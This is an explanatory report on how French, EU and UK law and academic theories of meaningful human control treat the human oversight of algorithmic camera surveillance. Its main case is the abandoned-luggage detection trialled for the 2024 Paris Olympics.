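# Human control of algorithmic surveillance systems, before and after they change

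## What is an algorithmic surveillance system, and where do people come into it?

An algorithmic surveillance system is software that analyses camera images or personal records and flags people or events for attention. Police forces, transport companies, town councils and border agencies use these systems, usually because they collect far more material than their staff can look at. SNCF, the French national railway, has about 70,000 cameras in its stations and trains and a few dozen people to watch them.

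Laws that permit this software generally require humans to stay in control of it. In May 2023, with the Paris Olympics a year away, the French parliament authorised a trial of camera-analysis software on condition that it stayed "permanently" under the control of the people running it. The same law set up a committee to evaluate the trial, the Comité d'évaluation, whose report *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025) records who did what, with which equipment and under whose authority.

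### From the camera to the concourse

A fixed camera in a Paris station films a suitcase standing alone and sends the video to a server. In ordinary video surveillance, nothing more happens unless somebody has that camera on screen. An algorithmic system adds a program that examines the video continuously.

The program's main component is a detector, a model that developers have trained on examples. The CNCDH's *Avis sur la surveillance de l'espace public* (2024), an opinion from France's national human rights commission, contrasts this with conventional software, in which a programmer writes the rules. To train a detector, developers feed in many short clips, each labelled to show whether the situation occurs in it, and the training process adjusts the model until its answers fit the labels. The developers never write down a definition of an abandoned bag, for example, so nobody can find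 the model's criteria by reading the code.

*Real-Time Deep Learning Method for Abandoned Luggage Detection in Video* (2018) describes one design, which works in two stages. The software first subtracts the usual background from the picture and removes everything that moves, leaving only what is new and still. In the paper's example, that is an underground train, a suitcase and two people. The second stage separates abandoned luggage from attended luggage and from other objects. This is difficult because whether a bag is abandoned depends on where its owner is, and the owner may be outside the frame. Commercial products may work differently, but they face the same difficulty.

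The detector produces a score, which may be a degree of confidence or a measured quantity, such as the number of people per square metre or the time a bag has been left alone. The system raises an alert when the score exceeds a set level, called the threshold. In one example from the Comité d'évaluation, the system raises an alert when nobody has stood beside a suitcase for a minute.

The alert then goes to the operator, the person who decides what to do about it. At SNCF the alert gave only the camera, date, time and type of event. No box or arrow marked the suitcase, so the operator had to find it, using nearby cameras if necessary, and work out whether its owner was standing just out of shot. RATP, which runs the Paris metro, would have liked the software to highlight the object, which would save the operator time. SNCF preferred its staff to analyse the picture without a hint.

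If the operator finds nothing wrong, the only further step is an entry in a log. If the bag still looks suspicious, someone goes to look at it. RATP added a second decision before anyone was sent. Operators in a separate room made the first check and rang the security control room, where staff decided whether to send a station agent or a security team. If the bag still looks dangerous after someone has seen it, bomb-disposal officers can be called in and a crowd held up.

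### Right and wrong alerts

The suitcase can turn out in four ways:

- **True positive:** someone has abandoned a bag and the system raises an alert.
- **False positive:** the system raises an alert although there is no abandoned bag.
- **False negative:** there is an abandoned bag and no alert comes.
- **True negative:** there is no abandoned bag and no alert.

In their work, operators see only the true and false positives, because only those trigger alerts. To count the misses, somebody has to watch the same footage without the software, or leave a bag on purpose and check whether the software detects it. The organisations in the French trial seldom did either.

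Precision is the share of alerts that are correct. If four out of ten alerts are for bags that really are abandoned, precision is 40%. Precision doesn't measure how many abandoned bags the system missed. It depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common the target is among everything the system examines. Nearly every bag in a station has an owner close by, so even a small error rate on attended bags can produce more false alerts than true ones.

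Lowering the threshold catches more abandoned bags but also flags more attended ones, and raising it does the reverse. Users in the French trial often chose higher thresholds to get fewer alerts. For crowd density, they commonly set the threshold above five people per square metre, which is why the system produced no density alerts at the Cannes film festival.

An organisation has to decide what counts as a correct alert. When the software flags a cleaner's bucket standing by itself, it has detected an unattended object, as its settings require, but it has also wasted the operator's time. The Comité d'évaluation therefore separates technical false positives, where the software misreads the image, from operational ones, where it reads the image correctly but the result is of no use. A precision figure means little unless the reader knows which of these the organisation counted as errors.

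Calibration is the work of setting zones, thresholds and hours for each camera, before and during use. In the French trial, staff first chose which events each camera should cover, drew the detection zones on its image and set the thresholds. They then ran the software on live video without acting on the alerts, and corrected the settings. This technical work determines who gets flagged. The CNCDH warned that choosing which type of vehicle to detect could indirectly single out part of the population.

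### Frozen and self-learning models

A frozen model is trained before the provider delivers it and does not learn further in use, so the same image with the same settings always gives the same score. A self-learning system changes its own rules based on the data it processes in use. The CNCDH mentions software that detects regularities in the images of a place after installation, so what the system treats as normal behaviour depends partly on what people do there.

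The French state excluded self-learning when it wrote the tender for the trial. This makes the system easier to examine, because the model being tested is the same one used in service. It also means that operators don't correct the system when they dismiss alerts. An operator who has dismissed forty alerts about the same bench will keep getting them unless somebody redraws the zone or the provider retrains the model. In a self-learning system, those dismissals might alter later alerts, and the operators would then be changing the system without anyone having decided to change it.

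Freezing the model does not freeze its error rate. A puddle that was not there during calibration can pass for a bag after rain.

### Events, faces and travel records

Bag detection is a form of event detection. The software flags a type of situation without identifying anyone, and the operator judges whether it is real and needs a response. The French decree allowed eight such events. *Caméras « augmentées » sur la voie publique*, a guide from the CNIL, the national data protection authority, lists them as abandoned objects, weapons, movement against the normal direction of traffic, entry into a forbidden zone, a person on the ground, crowd movements, excessive crowd density and fires.

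Facial recognition falls under separate rules because it identifies people by their physical features, and the French trial prohibited it. In live facial recognition, software compares the faces passing a camera with a watchlist. An officer then compares the two pictures in any possible match and decides whether to stop the person. In retrospective facial recognition, an investigator submits a face from recorded footage, receives a list of similar faces from a database, and decides whether any of them belongs to the same person.

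Some systems use records instead of cameras. Border agencies use software to check travellers' booking and identity records for names on a list or for combinations of details that analysts associate with risk. When the software flags a record, an officer reads it and decides whether to question or search the traveller.

Some systems fall between these types. Similarity search, which comes between event detection and facial recognition, follows a person by the colour of their clothes and their general build. SNCF and RATP had joined a European project, Prevent, that sought to use it to trace the owners of abandoned bags. The 2023 law made no provision for similarity search, and both companies cancelled the tests they had planned for 2024. The software in the French trial could report an abandoned bag but not search for its owner.

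### Who can change what

The phrase "under human control" doesn't specify which human. At least six parties have some control over the system that flagged the suitcase. The operator responds to the alerts, and a supervisor runs the control room. The deployer is the organisation using the system, here a railway company or police force, and the provider is the company that builds and updates it. An authorising official permits each use. In France, this is the prefect, the state's representative in each *département*. The regulator, here the CNIL, enforces data protection law. These parties had very different powers in the French trial.

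| | Dismiss an alert | Change a zone or threshold | Alter the model | Switch the system off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Yes | Not alone | No | No |
| Supervisor | Yes, by not sending a team | Can ask for it | No | Can ask for it |
| Deployer | Yes, through its staff | Yes, under ministry supervision | No | Yes |
| Provider | No | Yes, at the deployer's request | Yes | Not its decision |
| Authorising official | No | No | No | Yes, by ending the authorisation |
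| Regulator | No | No | No | Only by enforcing the law |

The Interior Ministry stood behind most of these arrangements. It bought the software and sent an agent to supervise every calibration.

Operators had the narrowest power. They could reject the software's results one at a time, but if a camera kept flagging the same maintenance crew, they had to ask the system's administrators to pause the analysis. The Comité d'évaluation regretted that operators could not do this themselves. Practice varied a little. The Paris police gave their operators two hours of training that included configuring the detections, while SNCF gave its operators no access to the provider's software.

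Only the provider could retrain the model, but it took no part in judging individual alerts. It learned about errors through the deployer and the ministry, and RATP complained that it could not deal directly with its provider, Wintics.

The prefect's authorisation was valid for a month at most and named the event, the area, the types of detection and the dates. It did not have to specify thresholds, and calibration needed no authorisation from the prefect. The prefect, who could stop the system, therefore did not set the values that determined how often it raised an alert. In Paris, the prefect of police gives the authorisation and also heads one of the forces that deployed the software. The CNIL received a compliance commitment and an impact assessment before each use, but the system could start without its approval.

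### In the loop and on the loop

A human is "in the loop" when an automated system needs that person's approval before each action. Wagner and Kuebler (2025), in their introduction to a collection of research on the subject, call the basic version of this arrangement a "human approval" model and consider it simplistic. A human is "on the loop" when the system acts by itself while the person monitors it, ready to intervene.

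The station operator is in the loop for alerts, because no team goes to the suitcase unless a human decides to send one. But nobody approves the software's decision not to raise an alert, so if it misses an abandoned bag, the bag stays where it is until somebody notices it unaided. The operator is on the loop for these misses at best, and only while they have time to keep watching cameras that have raised no alert. The municipal police in Cannes insisted during the trial that human control depended on officers continuing to search the images on their own initiative.

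A person can also hold either position on paper and control nothing. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, defines oversight as monitoring the system, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene. It describes operators who are formally involved but cannot do these things because they lack information, time or a working means of override. The law firm DLA Piper, commenting on a later EDPS (2026) checklist, likewise notes that a governance document may put a person in the loop while the actual workflow leaves that person little time. Before the Games began, the CNCDH predicted a similar problem in the French trial. It argued that because the software records every alert, operators would be inclined to send a team rather than ignore an alert, and would end up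 carrying out the machine's suggestions instead of controlling them.

The other difficulty is that a system can change after it is approved. An authority approves specific software for use with certain cameras, settings and purposes. A year later the provider may have updated the model, staff may have moved the thresholds, or the deployer may have switched on a function that was not there at the start. Hong Kong began building a new police camera network in 2024 and has since installed more than 5,000 cameras. In November 2026, Noovo Info's *Hong Kong active la reconnaissance faciale par IA sur son réseau* (2026) reported that facial recognition was now active on the network. French law still prevents this step. However, *Vidéosurveillance algorithmique* (Jusquiame, 2026), an investigation of software that the city of Toulouse tried out, quotes a speaker who said the technology was ready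 for street cameras to pick out one wanted person live from a photograph, if the law came to allow it.

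## What does the law ask of the people in charge?

The legal basis for the French trial was Article 10 of the law of 19 May 2023. The article allowed police, fire services and the security departments of SNCF and RATP to use detection software on images from existing cameras and drones. The purpose was to protect sports, recreational and cultural events at particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people. Under the text published in the Journal officiel (2023), the software's only permitted output is an alert for the predetermined events it is programmed to detect, and an alert cannot by itself justify a prosecution or a decision about an individual. The article also requires that the systems "remain permanently under the control" of the people responsible for running them.

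The law defines neither "control" nor "permanently". Legislators can secure human control by requiring a person to be present before anything happens, giving that person the power to intervene, or setting a required result, such as a maximum share of wrong alerts. A staff rota is enough to prove presence. To prove a power, the deployer has to show that staff can use it during a shift, and proving a result requires measuring errors. French, EU and British laws on the subject mostly require presence, and some add powers, but none sets a measurable result.

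### The duties around the control clause

Article 10 adds more specific duties to the control clause. The government must issue a decree setting the clearance and training conditions for staff who see the alerts. The system must log every alert automatically and go through a test phase in conditions similar to real use. Someone must specify how it can be interrupted at any moment. Once it is running, the deployer keeps a register of what followed each alert and who had access to the alerts. The prefect receives a weekly report and informs the CNIL at least every three months.

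These duties require a person to be present, because an alert alone can't justify action against anyone. They also require that somebody be able to stop the system, but they don't specify who, so the trial could comply with the law even though operators had to ask an administrator to pause a detection.

The control clause also leaves unclear who must have control. "The people responsible for running them" could mean the operators at the screens. But elsewhere in Article 10, the same French expression, *mise en œuvre*, describes the work of whole services, such as a police force or a transport company's security department. On that reading, the clause is satisfied if the organisation controls the software, even if the person reading the alerts controls very little.

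Parliament also weakened one of the supporting duties. The Senate had added a requirement that the systems include measures of human control and risk management. Vuilletet (2023), in *Amendement n° CL454*, called the addition justified but reworded it for the National Assembly, so that designers had to build the system with such measures in mind. The final law requires only that the system "permits" them. A deployer could satisfy this requirement by buying software that permits close human control, without exercising that control. The duty to exercise it would then have to come from the general control clause.

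### The deputies' challenge

The Conseil constitutionnel, France's constitutional court, can review a law before it takes effect if sixty deputies ask. In April 2023, more than sixty deputies from the left-wing and green groups did so. *Recours au Conseil constitutionnel sur le projet de loi* (Panot and Chatelain, 2023) sets out their complaint, which includes four arguments about human control.

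The most technical point was that humans have no real control over the criteria a model learns in training. If a type of clothing or a skin colour helped the model predict its target, the model would use it.

They also argued that the law offended human dignity by handing millions of images to a "non-human authority". They objected that parliament had left staff training to a government decree, although training was essential to prevent abuses. They also complained that the law did not formally include a principle of "human primacy", which the Conseil d'État, the government's adviser on bills, had proposed in December 2022. Under this principle, the software would operate only under the constant supervision of the people using it.

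This last complaint is stronger than it first looks. The Assemblée nationale's *Première séance du jeudi 23 mars 2023* (2023) shows that the control clause was already in the bill, but that clause differs from the Conseil d'État's wording. Under the Conseil d'État's wording, supervision is a condition of operation, so software that nobody is supervising should arguably be off. The control clause doesn't make operation depend on anyone watching, so a deployer could argue that the system stays under its control overnight because it can switch the system off in the morning.

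The French government (Gouvernement, 2023) replied in writing that parliament had taken care to keep the system under human control. It pointed to the control clause, the human-control measures and the fact that the system can be interrupted at any time. It mainly argued that an alert has no effect until authorised staff act on it. This answers the fear that software might order a stop or a search by itself, but not the deputies' point about learned criteria, which concerns who gets flagged. It also does not cover events for which the software raises no alert.

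### How the Conseil constitutionnel used the clause

The government's more ambitious defence was that the software took nothing further from anyone's privacy, because the cameras already existed and staff were already entitled to watch the pictures. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023* (2023) rejected this argument because systematic automated analysis considerably increases the number and precision of the facts that can be drawn from the same images. The law therefore needed special guarantees to protect privacy. Human control was one of them, and three paragraphs of the decision deal with it.

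Under paragraph 43, alerts only draw attention to an event and cannot by themselves be the basis of an individual decision, and the systems remain permanently under the control of those who run them. Under paragraph 44, as long as a system operates, it must be possible to verify that its criteria are objective and to check what data it processes, and the system must include human-control measures and risk management. The court wrote "include", as the Senate had, although the word in the law is "permits".

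The conclusion in paragraph 45 is that Parliament had ensured that the development, use and possible evolution of the systems remained permanently under the "control and mastery" of human beings. The control clause covers only the people running the system, but this conclusion also covers the provider's developers and whoever approves later changes.

The added word, *maîtrise*, matters because *contrôle* in French often means checking, as in a ticket inspection, while *maîtrise* means command of something. The court had used the word in 2018, when it ruled on administrative decisions taken by algorithm alone. According to the Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023* (2023), the authority responsible had to master the algorithm and its changes well enough to explain to the person concerned, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm had handled their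 case. If the word has the same sense in paragraph 45, somebody must be able to explain why the system raised an alert, which is hard even for the provider of a trained detector.

The court reached this conclusion by reading the law. The government had not yet issued the decree or obtained the software, so the court could not examine how it was supervised in practice. It found that parliament had provided for human control, not that operators would actually have it. The commentary also repeats the government's reason for wanting the software, which was that there were too few people to watch the cameras. In 2020 the Paris police had access to 3,762 cameras of their own and 37,800 belonging to others, and watching them all live was "materially impossible" according to the government's impact study. The same shortage of people limits how closely anyone can supervise the software.

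The court tightened the law in one place. Under Article 10, the prefect "may" end an authorisation when its conditions no longer hold. The court ruled that the prefect must end it immediately. The government had already accepted that this was an obligation. The decision contains no comparable instruction about operators, such as a duty to pause a detection that keeps producing false alerts.

### The same sentence in a shop

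Article 10 was due to expire in March 2025, but Parliament extended the trial. *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (La Quadrature du Net, 2026), a campaign group's review of a new security law, lists algorithmic video surveillance among that law's measures. A separate bill would let shopkeepers use detection software on their own cameras. In January 2026 Midy, the bill's rapporteur, proposed *Amendement n° CL26* (Midy, 2026), which copied Article 10's control clause into the bill word for word, and the committee adopted it. Midy presented the text as affirming human primacy, the principle that the deputies had found missing from the same sentence three years earlier.

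A companion amendment, *Amendement n° CL27* (Midy, 2026), changed some of the rules around the clause. It kept the training, the test phase, the interruption procedure and the register of alerts, and added that training must cover civil liberties and ethics. But it would allow the prefect's authorisation to last up to five years instead of one month. The CNIL would receive information every twelve months instead of every three, and the amendment omitted the weekly report to the prefect.

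The clause also means something different in a shop. In the 2024 trial, the people in charge worked in control rooms, where their job was to watch cameras. In a small shop, the person in charge may be a manager who is also serving customers. The bill would require that person to have clearance and training, but it would not require them to be free to look at the screen.

### Decisions based "solely" on automated processing

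EU data protection law focuses on the person affected by a decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Article 11 of the 2016 directive on police data requires member states to prohibit police and criminal justice authorities from making solely automated decisions that have adverse legal effects on someone or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises the decisions and provides safeguards, including at least the right to human intervention.

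Both rules apply only to decisions that are "solely" automated. If an organisation has an officer take part in the decision, the ban no longer applies, and the person affected loses the specific right to demand that a human step in. This gives organisations a reason to involve somebody, but not to give that person enough time to judge.

The EU's data protection authorities tried to close this gap in joint guidelines, revised in 2018. In their view, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must do more than be present; they must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. These requirements appear only in guidance.

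The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. SCHUFA calculated a person's score, and a bank decided whether to lend. The court held that the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a risk flag on a traveller's record might count as a decision if officers nearly always acted on it and the consequences for the traveller were serious enough. A deployer would therefore need to know how often its officers depart from the software's suggestion.

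Article 22 does little when the software flags an abandoned suitcase, because an alert about a bag is not a decision about a person, and sending someone to look at the bag probably isn't one either. It matters more when the software flags people, but only if the consequence is significant. Refusing to let someone board a plane may be significant enough, though a brief conversation with a station agent may not be.

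### "Meaningful human involvement" in Britain

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 of the UK GDPR. It defines a decision as based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Parallel provisions apply the same test to police forces. A decision that a person merely rubber-stamps therefore still counts as solely automated, a rule that is now in the statute instead of in guidance.

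The Act does not define meaningful involvement. It lists one factor to consider, which is how much the decision relies on profiling. The Secretary of State can declare by regulation that particular cases do or don't qualify, and could use that power to require a minimum review or to accept a quick glance as sufficient.

The consequences of failing the test have also changed. The old rule prohibited significant automated decisions with a few exceptions, while the new one permits most of them if the organisation informs people, hears their objections and offers human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, including biometric data used to identify someone. Police may withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, provided they reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable with meaningful human involvement. The human check then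 comes after the decision, which may already have affected the person.

### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules on human oversight. They apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk and divide the work between the provider and the deployer.

Article 14 is mainly about design. The provider must build the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this task must be able to:

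- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

The last two are powers to intervene, stated more clearly than in Article 10 of the French law. They belong to the person overseeing the system, not just to the organisation. The others concern what the overseer knows. It is odd to require awareness of automation bias, because operators can remember a warning about it from the provider's manual and still follow the machine. Article 14 does not require anyone to check whether operators do this.

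Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it presents a serious risk, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. The requirement of authority is the most useful one for an operator. Someone who has to ask an administrator before pausing a faulty detection arguably lacks it. However, the article leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when carrying out the provider's oversight measures, so the number of people on a shift is largely the deployer's choice.

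The Act sets a minimum number of people for human oversight in only one situation. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as facial recognition in a crowd, until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. According to the Act's preamble, one of them can be the operator, and the two may work for the same organisation. The rule does not specify how long they should look, or whether the second person may know the first person's conclusion.

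The two-person rule also does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Authorities in these areas are the most likely to use such systems on the public. A legislature can therefore remove the Act's only numerical staffing rule for its main users, although the rest of Article 14 would still apply.

None of these duties is in force yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them shortly beforehand. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include biometric identification and certain police and border systems. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules.

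### Is a bag detector high-risk?

Software that detects events in video is probably not high-risk under Annex III, which lists high-risk uses one by one and does not include event detection. Its biometric entries cover remote identification, sorting people by sensitive characteristics, and recognising emotions. Its police entries cover tools such as lie detectors and systems for evaluating evidence, assessing a person's risk of offending, and profiling people during investigations. A program that flags a suitcase, a fire or a dense crowd does none of these things.

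The deputies who challenged the French law argued that behaviour-recognition software necessarily processes biometric data. The Conseil constitutionnel used a narrower definition, under which data is biometric only if it allows or confirms the unique identification of a person. The AI Act's definition leaves out that condition. But processing data about a body makes a system high-risk only if the system also falls within one of the listed uses. A system that detects someone lying on the ground, without identifying them or inferring anything about their character, falls outside those uses.

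The boundary is less clear for shop software. The Act counts a system as emotion recognition if it infers people's emotions *or intentions* from biometric data. Software that registers a hand moving towards a bag might only be detecting a gesture. The case for calling it high-risk is stronger if the provider sells it as a way of spotting people who intend to steal. Whether the same program is high-risk could therefore depend on its stated purpose.

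The AI Act's oversight rules will not apply to most event detection, even after December 2027. A French station operator will still depend on national law and the employer's arrangements. Unlike the Act's oversight rules, Article 10 covers these systems, but it gives the operator no personal right to stop one.

### What the texts leave to the deployer

The differences between the texts are easier to see side by side.

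| | Presence | Power to intervene | Required result | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French Article 10 | Yes, before any individual decision | Yes, but the holder is not named | None | Who may stop the system |
| GDPR Article 22 and police directive Article 11 | Yes, unless an exception applies | On request, under most exceptions | None | How much review makes a decision more than "solely" automated |
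| UK 2025 Act | Only if the organisation wants to avoid the safeguards, or for some sensitive data | On request, with exceptions for police | None | What "meaningful" means |
| AI Act Articles 14 and 26 | Yes, for high-risk systems | Yes, for the person assigned | None in figures | How many people, and how much time they have |
| AI Act Article 14(5) | Two people per biometric match, with exceptions | Yes, by refusing to confirm | None | Whether the second check is independent |

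None of these laws specifies how many alerts one person may handle or how many seconds each alert should receive. The AI Act comes closest to regulating error. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and obliges the provider to declare the accuracy figures in the instructions for use. A deployer will therefore know what the provider measured, but the Act sets no minimum accuracy for using a system. Article 10 of France's 2023 Olympics law requires a test phase and a validation report, but it doesn't set a pass mark either.

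There is a reasonable case for leaving such numbers out of a statute. The right time limit for checking an alert may be under a minute for a fire and longer for a face, and a limit that suits a quiet station would fail on the night of a final. Parliament could still have required somebody to set and publish the numbers for each site, or added staffing to the details that the prefect must state in each authorisation. As the law stands, a control room with one trained operator can meet the express requirements whether that operator receives ten alerts an hour or three hundred.

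## When does a human check count as control?

An operator has about ten seconds to dismiss an "abandoned object" alert or pass it on before the next one arrives, and cannot see what triggered the alert. The log will show that a human checked it. That check counts as control under some of the main definitions but not under others.

### Tracking and tracing

In the debate on autonomous weapons, many governments and campaigners backed "meaningful human control" without having a detailed theory of it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that having a person in the loop is not enough, because that person may have too little information or too few options to influence the outcome, for instance if the job consists of "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on".

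In the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A phobia can stop someone from acting on a reason they fully accept, and brainwashing makes someone act on somebody else's reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on this theory by treating a machine as part of the process through which people act, which gives them two conditions for human control of a system.

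The first condition, tracking, requires that the system, including its operators, respond to the relevant human reasons and that it would respond differently if the facts were different. Their example is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background. It did well on its pictures, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

A bag detector can go wrong in a similar way. A railway wants alerts because somebody may have left a dangerous bag, but the software responds to any object that has stood alone for a minute. An operator who dismisses a cleaner's bucket and forwards the alert about a suitcase makes the station's response fit the railway's reason for wanting alerts. An operator with only ten seconds to decide may forward everything. The station then reacts to buckets as it does to bags, so tracking fails even though a human approved each step.

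Tracking also covers missed alarms, because the system must respond when a dangerous bag is there. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't demand perfection, but they leave others to decide how much reliability is enough. They point out that designers can also change the surroundings, for example by giving self-driving cars separate lanes. In a station, cleaners could leave their equipment outside the detection zone.

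The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system both to be able to understand what it can do and to realise that others may hold them responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a weapon whose programmers know its limits but expect the commanders to answer for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. A station could have the same gap if the provider's engineers know which objects the detector confuses, but only the operator expects to be questioned after an incident.

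This person need not be the operator. A manager who knows how the detector errs on each camera, and who answers for its settings, could satisfy the tracing condition. On this account, the station might keep control even if the operator understands very little, as long as the system's responses still fit the reasons for having it. This is close to the reading of French law that requires the organisation, rather than the person at the screen, to have control. The standard is also fairly forgiving, since a system that serves a bad purpose can meet it, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge.

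### Four conditions for the person at the screen

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, concentrate on the individual. They assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and argue that a person can do this only with all of the following:

- causal power, meaning that they can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects;
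- epistemic access, meaning that they know enough about the situation, their options and the likely consequences;
- self-control, meaning that they can choose any available course of action and follow it through, which includes staying attentive;
- fitting intentions, meaning that they want to reduce the risk.

The operator has causal power over the alert because nobody goes to look if they dismiss it. Their choice is therefore not what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option", such as a stop button that doesn't work. But they have no comparable power over an event that triggers no alert, or over a faulty detection that only an administrator can pause.

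Of the conditions for control, epistemic access is the one the operator is furthest from meeting. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person who has only a few seconds to react to a warning. They do count some fast reactions as real decisions, such as when someone hits the stop button by reflex because a factory robot is about to injure a worker. But that person can see the danger, while the station operator has to react just as fast without knowing what they are reacting to.

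RATP wanted a box drawn around the suitcase because it would help the operator find it. SNCF preferred an unmarked picture, and there is some support for that. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who see a system's output first tend to notice whatever fits it, so the extra information can make the operator's judgment less independent. The unmarked picture may be better when the operator has a minute to look, but an operator who has only ten seconds and must search for the bag may never find it.

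Reviewers' intentions depend partly on the paperwork required of them. People who must explain their decisions may look more carefully. But if they have to write a report only when they overrule the system, they may stop overruling it. The CNCDH similarly warned that operators would rather send a team than ignore a recorded alert.

Sterz and colleagues also argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are exactly what moral responsibility requires, so an operator who lacks one of them can't oversee the system effectively and isn't morally responsible for failing to do so. Operators may sense when they lack these conditions. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on human oversight that involved a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one. This is evidence of how people perceive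 their role, but it doesn't establish who was in fact responsible.

### Gates and switches

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) classify a person's causal role by asking whether the process would produce its result without them, instead of using the image of a loop. The person is a "gate" if they are a necessary step in the decision, and a "switch" if the process runs by default but they can stop or change it.

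An operator who has ten seconds to respond to an alert is a gate if the alert lapses when the time runs out, but a switch if the software then sends a team by itself, even though the screen and buttons are the same. The answer also depends on which steps one counts as part of the process. In the French trial, operators were gates for sending a team but not for raising an alert.

Baum and Laux define an overseer as someone in a corrective position who is systematically prepared to monitor the system and able to intervene, so as to reduce its risks substantially. A person who must click "approve" every time, but does so without judging, does not meet this definition, even though the process cannot continue without them. On their account, a well-prepared supervisor of the kind that Article 14 of the AI Act calls for may therefore protect people better than the human step that Article 22 of the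 GDPR seems to require.

The taxonomy also includes people who are not watching at the time. Some review the system's operation afterwards and correct its future behaviour, and others set limits in advance and revise them with experience. In a station, these could be the staff who review a week of dismissed alerts and the staff who set the thresholds. They may well have more influence over the system than the operator has, but they cannot intervene in a live case, such as a bag that is on the platform now.

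One person can be both gate and switch if an employer expects the operator who processes the alerts to also notice when the software is failing. Baum and Laux regard this as a design problem, because someone who helps to run a process has less critical distance from it. An operator with a queue to clear has a reason to finish each alert but little reason to ask whether the detector should be running at all.

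### The case against relying on human checks

The operator's click alone does not amount to control on any of these accounts. The critics go further and doubt that laws should rely on such checks at all. Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents from around the world in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, fourteen emphasised human discretion and seven called for "meaningful" human input. Green uses "oversight" to mean human judgement when an algorithm produces a particular result, which is the station operator's position.

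Green's first objection is that people can't do what these policies expect. Much of the support comes from experiments on automation bias, but the objection also rests on how organisations use algorithms. They often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. Green argues that judging someone else's prediction is harder than making one's own.

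The second objection is that human oversight makes flawed tools look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, software that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction. If the score may not change any sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it does change sentences, its quality matters and the judge's discretion can't substitute for that quality.

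Oversight can also shift blame onto the human operator. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares the human in an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A "moral crumple zone" protects the technology's reputation instead, because the nearest operator takes the blame despite having had limited control.

Elish's cases include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators mistakenly shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor because they had the wrong information. News coverage focused on human error, but a valve had jammed open, managers had ignored earlier problems with the filters, and the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank.

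The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people, shows how rules can produce this result. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and they failed to recover from a stall. Elish explains that an autopilot counts as working correctly under its certification if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when the handover goes wrong, only the human can be said to have malfunctioned.

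The French government defends the 2023 law with a similar argument. If an alert has no effect until staff act on it, whatever follows formally counts as the staff's action. The register of alerts will record the outcome, but Article 10 does not require it to show how many other alerts were waiting.

Green describes a case from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man after facial recognition software misidentified him. The companies behind the system blamed the investigators, as did the police chief, who had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators had done poor work, but they had not chosen to buy the system.

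In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) criticise the phrase "human in the loop". In an engineer's control loop, a controller receives information from sensors and sends instructions back to the machine. In everyday speech, being kept in the loop means receiving news, usually with no need to act. A seller can therefore use the phrase to suggest that a person controls the system when that person is only kept informed. Wilson and colleagues call this humanwashing, by analogy with greenwashing, and advise readers to ask what effect the human has and what evidence there is for it.

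### Which objections survive better design?

Green's argument about skill is weaker for bag detection than for risk scores. A railway uses the software to cover more cameras, and there is no obvious reason to think the software is better than a person looking at the right picture at judging whether a suitcase has an owner. Wilson and colleagues cite a review of more than a hundred studies in which humans and AI together did worse overall than the better of the two alone, but did better where the AI had not outperformed the human. Checking bag alerts is therefore one of the more promising jobs for a human reviewer, if the reviewer has time to look.

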